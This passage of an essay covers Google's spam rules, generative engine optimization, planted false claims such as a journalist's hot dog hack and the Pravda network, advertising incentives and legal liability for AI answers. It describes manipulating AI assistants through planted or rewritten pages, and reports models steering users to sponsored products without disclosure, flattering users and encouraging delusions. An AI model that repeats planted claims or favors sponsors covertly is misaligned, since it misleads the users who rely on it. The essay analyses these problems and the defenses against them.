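The third rule covers rented reputation, in which a respected website publishes an outsider's pages so that they rank higher than they would elsewhere. An example is a "best casinos" page on a medical site. This works because Google generally presumes that a page is as good as the rest of its domain. In the simplified ranking formula used earlier for high-stakes topics, the health service's page scored 0.80 and the blog 0.60. If the blogger could move the same article to a site with an authority of 0.9, its relevance would still be 0.9, so it would score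 0.90 and come first. A page gains more from a respected host when the search engine relies more on authority.

Google gave site owners until May 5, 2024, to comply with the third rule. It later warned, in *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024), that moving the offending pages to another established site could cause the same problem there. The penalty now depends on where the searcher is. In most of the world, Google's staff can penalize the pages by hand. For users in the European Economic Area, Google may instead rank that part of the site separately from the rest. The European version seems better suited to the problem because it removes only the borrowed reputation.

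Google aimed to cut "unhelpful" content by 40% with the March 2024 update as a whole, according to Search Engine Journal's *An In-Depth Look At Google Spam Policies Updates And What Changed* (2024). None of the three rules depends on whether a page is correct. A spammer could break the first rule by generating a thousand pages with the right doses, and a single carefully written page with a wrong dose breaks none of them.

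Google put more emphasis on accuracy on October 1, 2026, when it told site owners that it is "critical to manually factcheck and review all AI-generated content" before publishing (Rijo, 2026, *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*). This is good advice, but Google can't see whether anyone has followed it.

### Writing for the assistant

Once AI systems began to summarize web pages, site owners wanted to appear in the summaries. Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023), in *GEO*, named this work "generative engine optimization" and were the first to measure its effect. For each question, they took the top five Google results and had GPT-3.5 write an answer with citations. They then rewrote one of the five pages, chosen at random, and measured how much more of the answer was based on it:

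visibility = Σ wₛ e^(−pₛ/n) / W

The sum includes only the sentences that cite the page. wₛ is the number of words in a sentence, pₛ is its position, n is the number of sentences in the answer, and W is the answer's total number of words. In a ten-sentence answer, a 20-word sentence counts as about 16 words if it comes second and 8 if it comes ninth. The researchers then scaled the scores so that those of all the cited pages added up to 100%.

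Before rewriting, a page's visibility in AI answers averaged 19.3%. The best of nine rewriting methods raised this to 27.2%, a relative gain of 41%. On Perplexity, a commercial AI search service, the best gain on this measure was about 22%. Keyword stuffing, an old search spam trick, lowered visibility on both systems.

When Aggarwal and colleagues rewrote all five pages, the lowest-ranked ones gained the most visibility. With one method, the fifth page's visibility more than doubled while the first page's fell by 30%. The researchers welcomed this as a chance for small websites to compete with large ones. But a spam page that Google has pushed down to fifth place would have the same chance, since an assistant may read all five results even though few people click on the fifth.

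These gains can't last if everyone uses the same methods. The shares always add up to 100%, so the 7.9 points that one page gained came from the other four. *C-SEO Bench* (2025) found that gains shrank as more competing sites adopted the methods. Most methods hardly worked even before other sites joined in. The survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) notes that only three of the benchmark's 54 combinations of method and subject area brought a significant gain, none of them in question answering. With the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce one or two. Traditional search optimization, which moves a page higher in the list the model receives, worked much better. A search engine's defenses against ranking spam are therefore still valuable when an assistant writes the answer.

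A newer test, *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found larger effects. The researchers invented 80 brands and put six product pages for each on a public website. The six products had the same specifications and nearly the same price. One page was plain, and each of the others was produced with a different strategy. The researchers then asked assistants to read all six and rank them.

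| Assistant | Most successful strategy ranked first |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-6) | 76.3% |
| Grok (Expert mode) | 67.5% |
| Gemini 3.6 Thinking | 66.3% |
| Pure chance | 16.7% |

The winning strategy had used feedback from ChatGPT's rankings, which helps explain why it did much better than general recipes. It backfired on Claude Sonnet 5.5, which received the text directly instead of opening web pages. Claude most often ranked the plain page first and gave this strategy an average rank of 5.56 out of 6.

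The rewriting also made some pages less accurate. A program that checked numbers in the descriptions against the product specifications flagged 86 of the 400 rewritten descriptions, including all 80 from a strategy that adds statistics. A shopper who trusted the flagged numbers could buy the wrong product.

Kong and colleagues gave the assistants the pages' addresses, and no independent reviews of the invented brands existed. The results therefore show how easily wording can sway an assistant that has found a page and has nothing to check it against, but not how often an assistant would find such a page.

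Getting a page cited may also help its owner less than it seems. The search consultant Lily Ray examined 100 searches for business software, looking at companies that put themselves first on their own "best of" lists. According to Rijo, 83% of the Google AI answers that cited such a list didn't recommend the company that wrote it. Ray sells advice to companies that Google has demoted, so she has a commercial interest in the subject. It is also unclear from her figure whether Google's spam defenses or the model's own judgment produced the result.

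### The hot dog champion

In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain, in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, described planting the false claim that he could eat more hot dogs than any other technology journalist. ChatGPT and Google then repeated it to people who asked. According to the headline, this took him 20 minutes.

This was an almost perfect data void. Nobody else had ranked technology journalists by how many hot dogs they could eat, so nothing contradicted Germain. The same trick would be much harder with the paracetamol limit. But many serious subjects have almost as little written about them, such as a new company, a rare supplement or an obscure local official. An assistant could reduce the risk by saying when its only source for a claim is the person who benefits from it.

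### The Pravda dispute

A campaign with far more pages led to a dispute about how vulnerable assistants are. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that a Moscow-based network of websites called Pravda published false claims to influence AI models instead of human readers (*A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools*, 2025). The network had 150 domains and had published about 3.6 million articles, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*.

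NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on false claims from the network. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33.5% of answers, debunked them in 48.2% and were inconclusive in the rest.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, found a much smaller problem. In April 2025 the researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, asking each question four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, only 21 (5%) supported a false claim, 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, and four did both.

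Five of the researchers' 13 questions came from NewsGuard, five closely matched obscure Pravda stories, and three were about well-known false claims that reputable media had debunked.

| Questions | Answers | Answers citing Pravda |
|---|---|---|
| From NewsGuard | 160 | 14 |
| Matching obscure Pravda stories | 160 | 20 |
| Well-known false claims | 96 | 0 |

They concluded that the chatbots cited Pravda mostly because good sources were missing, and found little evidence of successful "grooming", the deliberate planting of falsehoods for AI systems to learn or retrieve. They also criticized NewsGuard for using obscure questions, not publishing all of them, and mixing up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as false. The last criticism seems inconsistent with NewsGuard's breakdown, which counts debunked claims separately.

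The study is good evidence that 33.5% is far too high for ordinary news questions, but weaker evidence against manipulation. Somebody who publishes millions of articles can fill a data void on purpose, and the researchers acknowledge that people can create such voids artificially. Deliberate planting would also work best on obscure subjects, where the Pravda citations appeared. Lawfare distinguishes false stories that reach AI systems unintentionally, after spreading widely, from direct attempts to corrupt the systems. The distinction matters for assigning blame, but users get the same false answer in both cases.

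The sample is also smaller than it looks, because the 416 answers came from only 13 questions. Copilot produced almost all the Pravda citations, and Gemini supported false claims most often, in 13.5% of its answers. Gemini's answers to the same question conflicted 17% of the time, so someone who tests each question only once can easily miss a problem.

Even a correct answer can make a bad source look respectable. Of the 30 answers that cited Pravda without supporting a false claim, only one explicitly called the site a source of disinformation, and about a third presented it as one of several "conflicting reports". The think tank ISD, which tested four chatbots on a broader set of Russian state-linked sources, found that questions about peace talks led to twice as many citations of such sources as questions about Ukrainian refugees.

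### Which defenses carry over

On May 15, 2026, Google clarified that its spam rules cover all AI-generated responses in its search engine, but it added no new prohibitions (PPC Land, 2026). The current rules define spam to include "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". A site that breaks them may rank lower or disappear from the results. In June, *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026) cited a Cornell Tech paper on why such manipulation is hard to stop at its source.

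How well search's old defenses work for an assistant depends on whether the false text is on a page the assistant retrieves or was in the training data and has already influenced the model's parameters.

| Defense | False page retrieved for an answer | False text already learned in training |
|---|---|---|
| Demoting sites | Works if the model no longer receives the page | No effect on the current model |
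| Trust from checked sites | Works where trusted sites cover the subject | Can only filter data for the next model |
| Manual penalties | Work against known sites | No effect on the current model |
| Secrecy about signals | Weak | May slow attackers down |
| Frequent updates | Work for a time | No effect unless developers also retrain the model |

Demoting a site can protect an assistant starting with the next question, but only if the page drops out of the set the model reads. Aggarwal and colleagues' results suggest that moving it from first place to fifth may not be enough. The visible ranking is also an incomplete guide to what the model reads. Xu and colleagues found that almost 30% of the websites cited in AI Overviews were missing from the first page of results for the same search.

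Spreading trust through links from hand-checked sites, as TrustRank does, should work well against a network like Pravda, because good sites have few honest reasons to link to it. The method works less well when trusted sites let in links to bad ones. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found that Wikipedia articles often cited the network. Wikipedia would be an obvious choice for a list of trusted sites, so developers would have to keep checking it. In a data void, the assistant should say that it found no reliable source.

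Manual penalties can be practical even against a network with 3.6 million articles, because a small team can block its 150 domains in a day without reviewing each article. The network's owners can register more domains, but these would start without a reputation, which is why Google's rules on expired domains and rented reputation matter. A penalty from Google protects only systems that use Google's results. Other assistants need their own lists of blocked domains or a search supplier that keeps one.

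Keeping an assistant's workings secret offers much less protection when attackers can ask it questions and see what it recommends. Aggarwal and colleagues' methods required no knowledge of how the system worked, and the winning strategy in Kong and colleagues' test used ChatGPT's answers as feedback. Limiting automated questions would make this trial and error slower and more expensive, and Google already bans automated queries to its search engine. Attackers who target training data get feedback much more slowly, because they have to wait for a new model to see whether their text had any effect.

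Google is updating its defenses more often. By early October 2026 it had released four spam updates that year, and the interval between them had shrunk to 37 days, according to Rijo. *Google November 2026 Broad Core Update Is Done Rolling Out* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Google then finished a broader update of its main ranking systems on November 24, after a 14-day rollout. More frequent updates give a spam site less time to make money. But in the example at the start of this section, an AI-written site that lasted only 37 days would still earn $185 on costs of about $11.50. Google would have to catch the site within two days to make it unprofitable.

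Demoting or deleting a page doesn't remove a falsehood that a model has already learned, because it doesn't change the model's parameters. Developers can remove known spam before they train the next model, but that takes months. In the meantime, they can train the current model further on the correct facts, or have it search reliable pages for subjects that attract propaganda. Searching reliable pages usually works better against a large campaign, because correcting false claims one at a time has the same weakness as blocking search queries one at a time.

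The Pravda tests don't show whether the false claims came from web search or from what the model learned in training. Researchers could find out by repeating the questions with web search switched off. If the false claims disappear, cleaning up the search results should solve most of the problem. If they remain, the developer has to correct the model itself.

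## Advertising, disclosure and legal responsibility, 1998–2026

A company must pay to check its answers, but it usually loses nothing when a user believes a wrong one. Companies therefore need an outside reason to keep paying for accuracy, such as fear of losing users or ending up in court, and advertising often gives them a reason not to.

In a 1998 appendix to the paper that introduced Google, Brin and Page wrote that they expected search engines funded by advertising to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". One of their prototype's top results for "cellular phone" was a study of how phones distract drivers. They wrote that an engine that sold advertisements to phone companies would have trouble justifying that result to those companies.

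Some of this bias is easy to see. The search engine OpenText reportedly sold the top places for particular queries, which caused an uproar. A small secret ranking boost for friendly companies would be much harder to detect. Brin and Page also noticed that a search engine can profit from poor results. One major engine didn't return a large airline's home page when people searched for the airline's name, and the airline had bought an expensive advertisement for that query, which it wouldn't have needed if the results had been better.

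Google began selling search advertisements in 2000 and kept them separate from the unpaid results. In 2002 the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) told search companies to label paid results clearly. Labels help users recognize paid rankings, but a search engine that labels them honestly can still earn more when its unpaid results are poor.

### Baidu and Wei Zexi

Baidu, China's largest search engine, mixed paid and unpaid results much more freely. Wei Zexi, a 21-year-old student with a rare cancer called synovial sarcoma, searched it for treatment. A prominent paid listing led him to a Beijing hospital that offered an experimental immunotherapy. His family spent more than 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) on the therapy, but it didn't work. He described the experience online before he died in April 2016.

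After a public outcry, China's internet regulator investigated and found that Baidu's paid listings had influenced Wei's choice. In May it ordered Baidu to label paid results clearly, limit them to 30% of a page, stop ranking them mainly by price, and give more weight to the advertiser's credibility.

A simple version of such a ranking multiplies the bid by a credibility score. Suppose a dubious clinic bids 100 yuan per click and has a credibility score of 0.2, while a good hospital bids 30 yuan and has a score of 0.9. The hospital ranks first, 27 to 20, although the clinic bid more. Baidu then earns at most 30 yuan from a click that could have brought in 100.

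In June Baidu cut its revenue forecast for the quarter from 20.11–20.58 billion yuan to 18.1–18.2 billion, a drop of about 11%. That gives a rough idea of what stricter standards for medical advertising cost the company at first. Chinese state television had exposed Baidu's paid listings for unlicensed medical businesses in 2008, but the bad publicity hadn't been enough to make the company accept that cost.

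### Google's emails of 2019

Google's conflict was less blatant. On February 5, 2019, advertising executive Jerry Dischler declared a "code yellow", Google's term for an urgent internal problem, over search revenue, according to an email that the US Department of Justice published. The next day Gomes, the head of search, wrote to colleagues that "we are getting too close to the money". He did not object to wanting more users and queries, but thought his team was becoming too involved with advertising. He ended by saying he was "getting concerned that growth is all we are thinking about", as quoted in The Star's *Google's 2019 'Code Yellow' blurred line between search, ads* (2023).

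His worry was technically sound. In another email shown at the antitrust trial, Gomes pointed out that Google could easily get more queries by hurting users, for example by turning off spelling correction. The Bing bug had accidentally increased queries by hurting users too.

The pressure continued in May, when Dischler wrote that his team wanted to reverse a "query-driven revenue loss" and was "neutral to mechanism", according to an exhibit from the US Department of Justice (2023). He also wrote that the search team was helping to speed up a new mobile layout that would be "very revenue positive", Search Engine Journal reported.

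These emails prove that the advertising side pressured the search team, but not that Google made its results worse. The technology writer Ed Zitron went further and argued that Google's March 2019 ranking update had undone earlier improvements in quality. Google called this "baseless speculation" and said the update, like all such updates, was meant to improve results. Zitron's *In Response To Google* called that reply unfair and cited press coverage from the time. Google could largely settle the argument by publishing its raters' IS scores from before and after the update.

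Users also put little pressure on Google to maintain quality. In its 2024 ruling, the US District Court for the District of Columbia described a 2020 Google study that found the company wouldn't lose search revenue even if it significantly reduced the quality of its results. Google paid more than $26 billion in 2021 to be the default search engine on phones and in browsers, nearly four times its other search-specific costs combined. With so little competition, the standards of people like Gomes probably did more to protect quality than the market did.

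Assistants face stronger competition, and a dissatisfied user can switch between ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in a minute. But competition only gives companies a reason to fix the faults that users notice.

### Advertisements in ChatGPT

In 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling", according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026). On February 9, 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT for adults in the United States on its Free and Go plans. By the end of August the advertisements were earning revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion (OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI*, 2026). By October they had reached 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them (OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*).

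OpenAI promises in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." It labels ads and shows them separately from the answer. It chooses them by the topic of the conversation and, depending on the user's settings, by past chats and past responses to ads. Ads are not allowed near sensitive or regulated subjects such as health and politics. This restriction resembles Google's treatment of high-stakes topics and would have ruled out the kind of listing that misled Wei.

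EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how OpenAI selects and places ads in ChatGPT. One system searches for ads that match the conversation, and a language model proposes others. Software checks them for relevance and compliance with policy, and an auction sets their placement and price. These steps use different models and code from those that write the answer.

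An experiment suggests that this separation matters a great deal. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 frequent e-book readers each choose a book with the help of a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so participants choosing by chance would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

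| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy at spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Sponsored books gained a great deal from the chatbot's arguments but little from a good position. The drop from 61.2% to 55.5% with labels wasn't statistically significant, so labels are no substitute for keeping sponsors out of the answer. Participants who had used a persuasive chatbot were about as willing as the others to keep their book instead of taking a dollar. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were no worse on average than the rest.

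Sponsored products may well be worse than the alternatives. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models a choice between a cheap flight and a sponsored one at nearly twice the price. The instructions encouraged the models to favor the sponsor but didn't require it. Eighteen recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1 and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. In a related test, models rarely lied about the flights, but they often didn't mention that a recommendation was sponsored. A factual accuracy score would miss most of this bias, because an answer can favor the sponsor without containing a false statement.

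Users can partly protect themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated these experiments with twelve models and found that a short added request from the user removed every model's preference for sponsored products, except harmful ones. But most people won't think to add such a request, so developers still have to solve the problem.

OpenAI's design avoids the arrangement that both experiments tested, provided it works as described. But separate code doesn't stop a company from training its assistant to keep conversations going. If vague answers stretch a question from one message to three, the company gets three chances to show an advertisement. Subscriptions have a different drawback. The customer pays a fixed price, so the company saves money by checking its answers less.

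OpenAI reported in March 2026 that advertisements had not affected its measures of users' trust, but trust is weak evidence of accuracy. Outsiders could run a better test, because OpenAI lets people on the Free plan turn off advertisements in exchange for fewer messages. Researchers could ask the same questions from accounts with and without advertisements, then have graders compare the answers without knowing which type of account each came from. This would reveal any direct influence of advertisements on answers, but not a change that OpenAI had made to the model for everyone.

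### What outsiders can check

Google gave outsiders a standard to hold it to when it published its rater guidelines. Anyone could see that a neo-Nazi page at the top of the results for a question about the Holocaust was a failure by Google's own rules. Readers can also compare editions to see when Google tightened a definition, or use the guidelines to rate a page themselves.

But the guidelines contain no scores. The government's lawsuit is the main reason the public knows how the IS score works, how long Google keeps click data, and that raters' scores help train its ranking models. The parties exchanged millions of pages, and the court admitted more than 3,500 exhibits. The record still has gaps because Google failed to preserve some employees' chat messages.

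The case was about Google's contracts with companies such as Apple, so most of what it revealed about search quality was incidental. As part of the remedies, the US District Court for the District of Columbia ordered Google in 2025 to disclose material changes to its advertising auctions but not its measurements of accuracy. This was reasonable in an antitrust case, but outsiders will probably have to wait for another lawsuit to learn how those measurements have changed.

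### The developers' own rules

The rater guidelines' nearest equivalents for AI assistants are OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which the company published in a much longer form in January 2026. Both documents describe how the assistant should behave, and each company uses its own in training.

The Model Spec tells the assistant not to lie, to avoid factual errors, and not to flatter users. It asks the assistant to express doubt when that doubt should affect what the user does, especially if the stakes are high. It ranks a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This puts "I don't know" above a wrong guess, as Kalai and colleagues recommended for tests, but without their explicit penalty for errors.

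Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should assert only what it believes to be true and should not tell even white lies. Claude's confidence should match the evidence, even when that conflicts with the position of an official scientific or government body. Google's rater guidelines rely much more on established expert consensus. Anthropic's rule would have helped in March 2020, when the World Health Organization denied that Covid was airborne. It also carries more risk, because a model that is overconfident in its reasoning could depart from good medical advice.

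Outsiders can partly test whether AI models follow their developers' published rules. *SpecEval* (2025) extracts rules from a developer's published document, generates prompts to test each one, and has the developer's own models judge the replies. Across 16 models from six developers, it found compliance gaps of up to 20%. Using the developer's own models as judges avoids the objection that a rival's model graded unfairly. But it also makes the grading circular, so questions with known answers are a better test of factual accuracy.

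Outsiders can't easily test whether a model believes what it asserts, or see which answers earned rewards in training. A written rule may also have little influence on the decision to release a model. OpenAI's Model Spec warned against sycophancy in February 2025, two months before the company released the flattering version of GPT-4o without a test for sycophancy.

### European law

The European Union's Digital Services Act places special duties on search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission designated Google Search and Bing as subject to these duties in 2023. Each year, the companies must assess the risks their search engines pose, including to public health and elections, reduce those risks, and pay for an independent audit. They must also give approved researchers access to data. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

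The law doesn't require every result to be true, and most false statements about medicine are legal. But a company that ignored repeated errors about drug doses would have trouble explaining how it was managing a risk to public health.

AI Overviews are part of Google Search, and in 2024 the Commission asked both Google and Bing how they dealt with hallucinations. It is less clear whether ChatGPT counts as a search engine, which the law defines as a service that searches, in principle, all websites and returns results "in any format". ChatGPT fits that definition much better when it searches the web than when it answers from its training alone. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function for the six months to September 2025, and at the end of that year the Commission was considering whether to designate it.

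Other European laws cover parts of the gap. The AI Act requires accuracy from "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess credit, but doesn't normally classify a general assistant as high-risk. Data protection law requires personal data to be accurate. The campaign group noyb relied on this requirement in a 2025 complaint on behalf of a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of his children.

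From December 9, 2026, new EU rules on defective products will explicitly cover software, but it isn't clear that they will cover bad advice. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice applied the old rules to an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader suffered a toxic reaction, but the court held that the wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. A lawyer for an injured ChatGPT user would have to argue that the court's reasoning about a printed newspaper doesn't apply to software that generates advice.

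### Who answers for a false answer

In the United States, section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. This protects search engines even when they present a page badly. Colin O'Kroley sued Google because the excerpt under a search result put the words "indecency with a child", from a different case, right before his name. A federal appeals court ruled against him in 2016 because Google had only shortened and displayed another site's text.

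Section 230's protection doesn't cover information that the company helped to create. An AI Overview that summarized the same page as "O'Kroley was charged with indecency" would contain a sentence that no website had written. Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a hearing in 2023 that AI-generated content might fall outside section 230 for this reason.

A company could reply that a summary that closely follows its source is still essentially the source's information. If courts accept this, legal protection will depend on whether the source actually makes the claims in the summary. Google would have a fairly good defense for a false claim that came from a cited page, and a weak one for a false claim that the model added. Companies would then have a financial reason to check their answers against their sources, but not to check whether the sources are right.

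Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025, alleging that an AI Overview contained a false claim, which none of the cited pages supported, that the state's attorney general was suing the company for deceptive sales practices. Wolf River says customers cancelled contracts, and it is seeking at least $110 million. Its case is stronger than most because it can point to lost business.

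By the end of 2025, no US jury had decided a defamation case over AI-generated text. The radio host Mark Walters had sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial, partly because OpenAI had warned users about errors and partly because the journalist hadn't believed the claim. Walters also couldn't show that OpenAI had been negligent or that he had suffered any loss. If other courts give such warnings as much weight, a company may find it cheaper to add a disclaimer than to fix the errors.

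Defamation law protects reputations, so it doesn't help someone who takes a wrong dose. Older cases about books offer little help either. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled against two people who needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms and eating a poisonous one. The court held that the publisher had no duty to check the author's facts. An AI developer is in a weaker position than that publisher because its own system wrote the text. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the design of Character.AI's chatbot to proceed.

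State governments are now testing another approach. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, following a suit by Florida in June, Tech Policy Press reported. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when it wasn't, and that the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged delusions, among other harms. OpenAI points to its protections for young users and says it wants to work with the states on industry-wide rules. Claims about how OpenAI described its product have one advantage over a defamation suit. The statements are plainly the company's own, so section 230 offers little protection for them.

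The FTC can also act against deceptive statements by companies. According to CBS News, the agency confirmed in October 2026 that it had sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, and it reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Axios reported later that month that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic has warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change its models.

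*Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) notes that Senator Edward Markey has questioned seven AI companies about advertising and proposed a ban on chatbot advertisements aimed at minors. Companies don't have to answer a senator's letter, but the FTC could subpoena OpenAI for the training records and experiments that would show whether advertisements influence ChatGPT's answers. That power may discourage companies from making specific promises, since a vague commitment to helpfulness is much harder to break.
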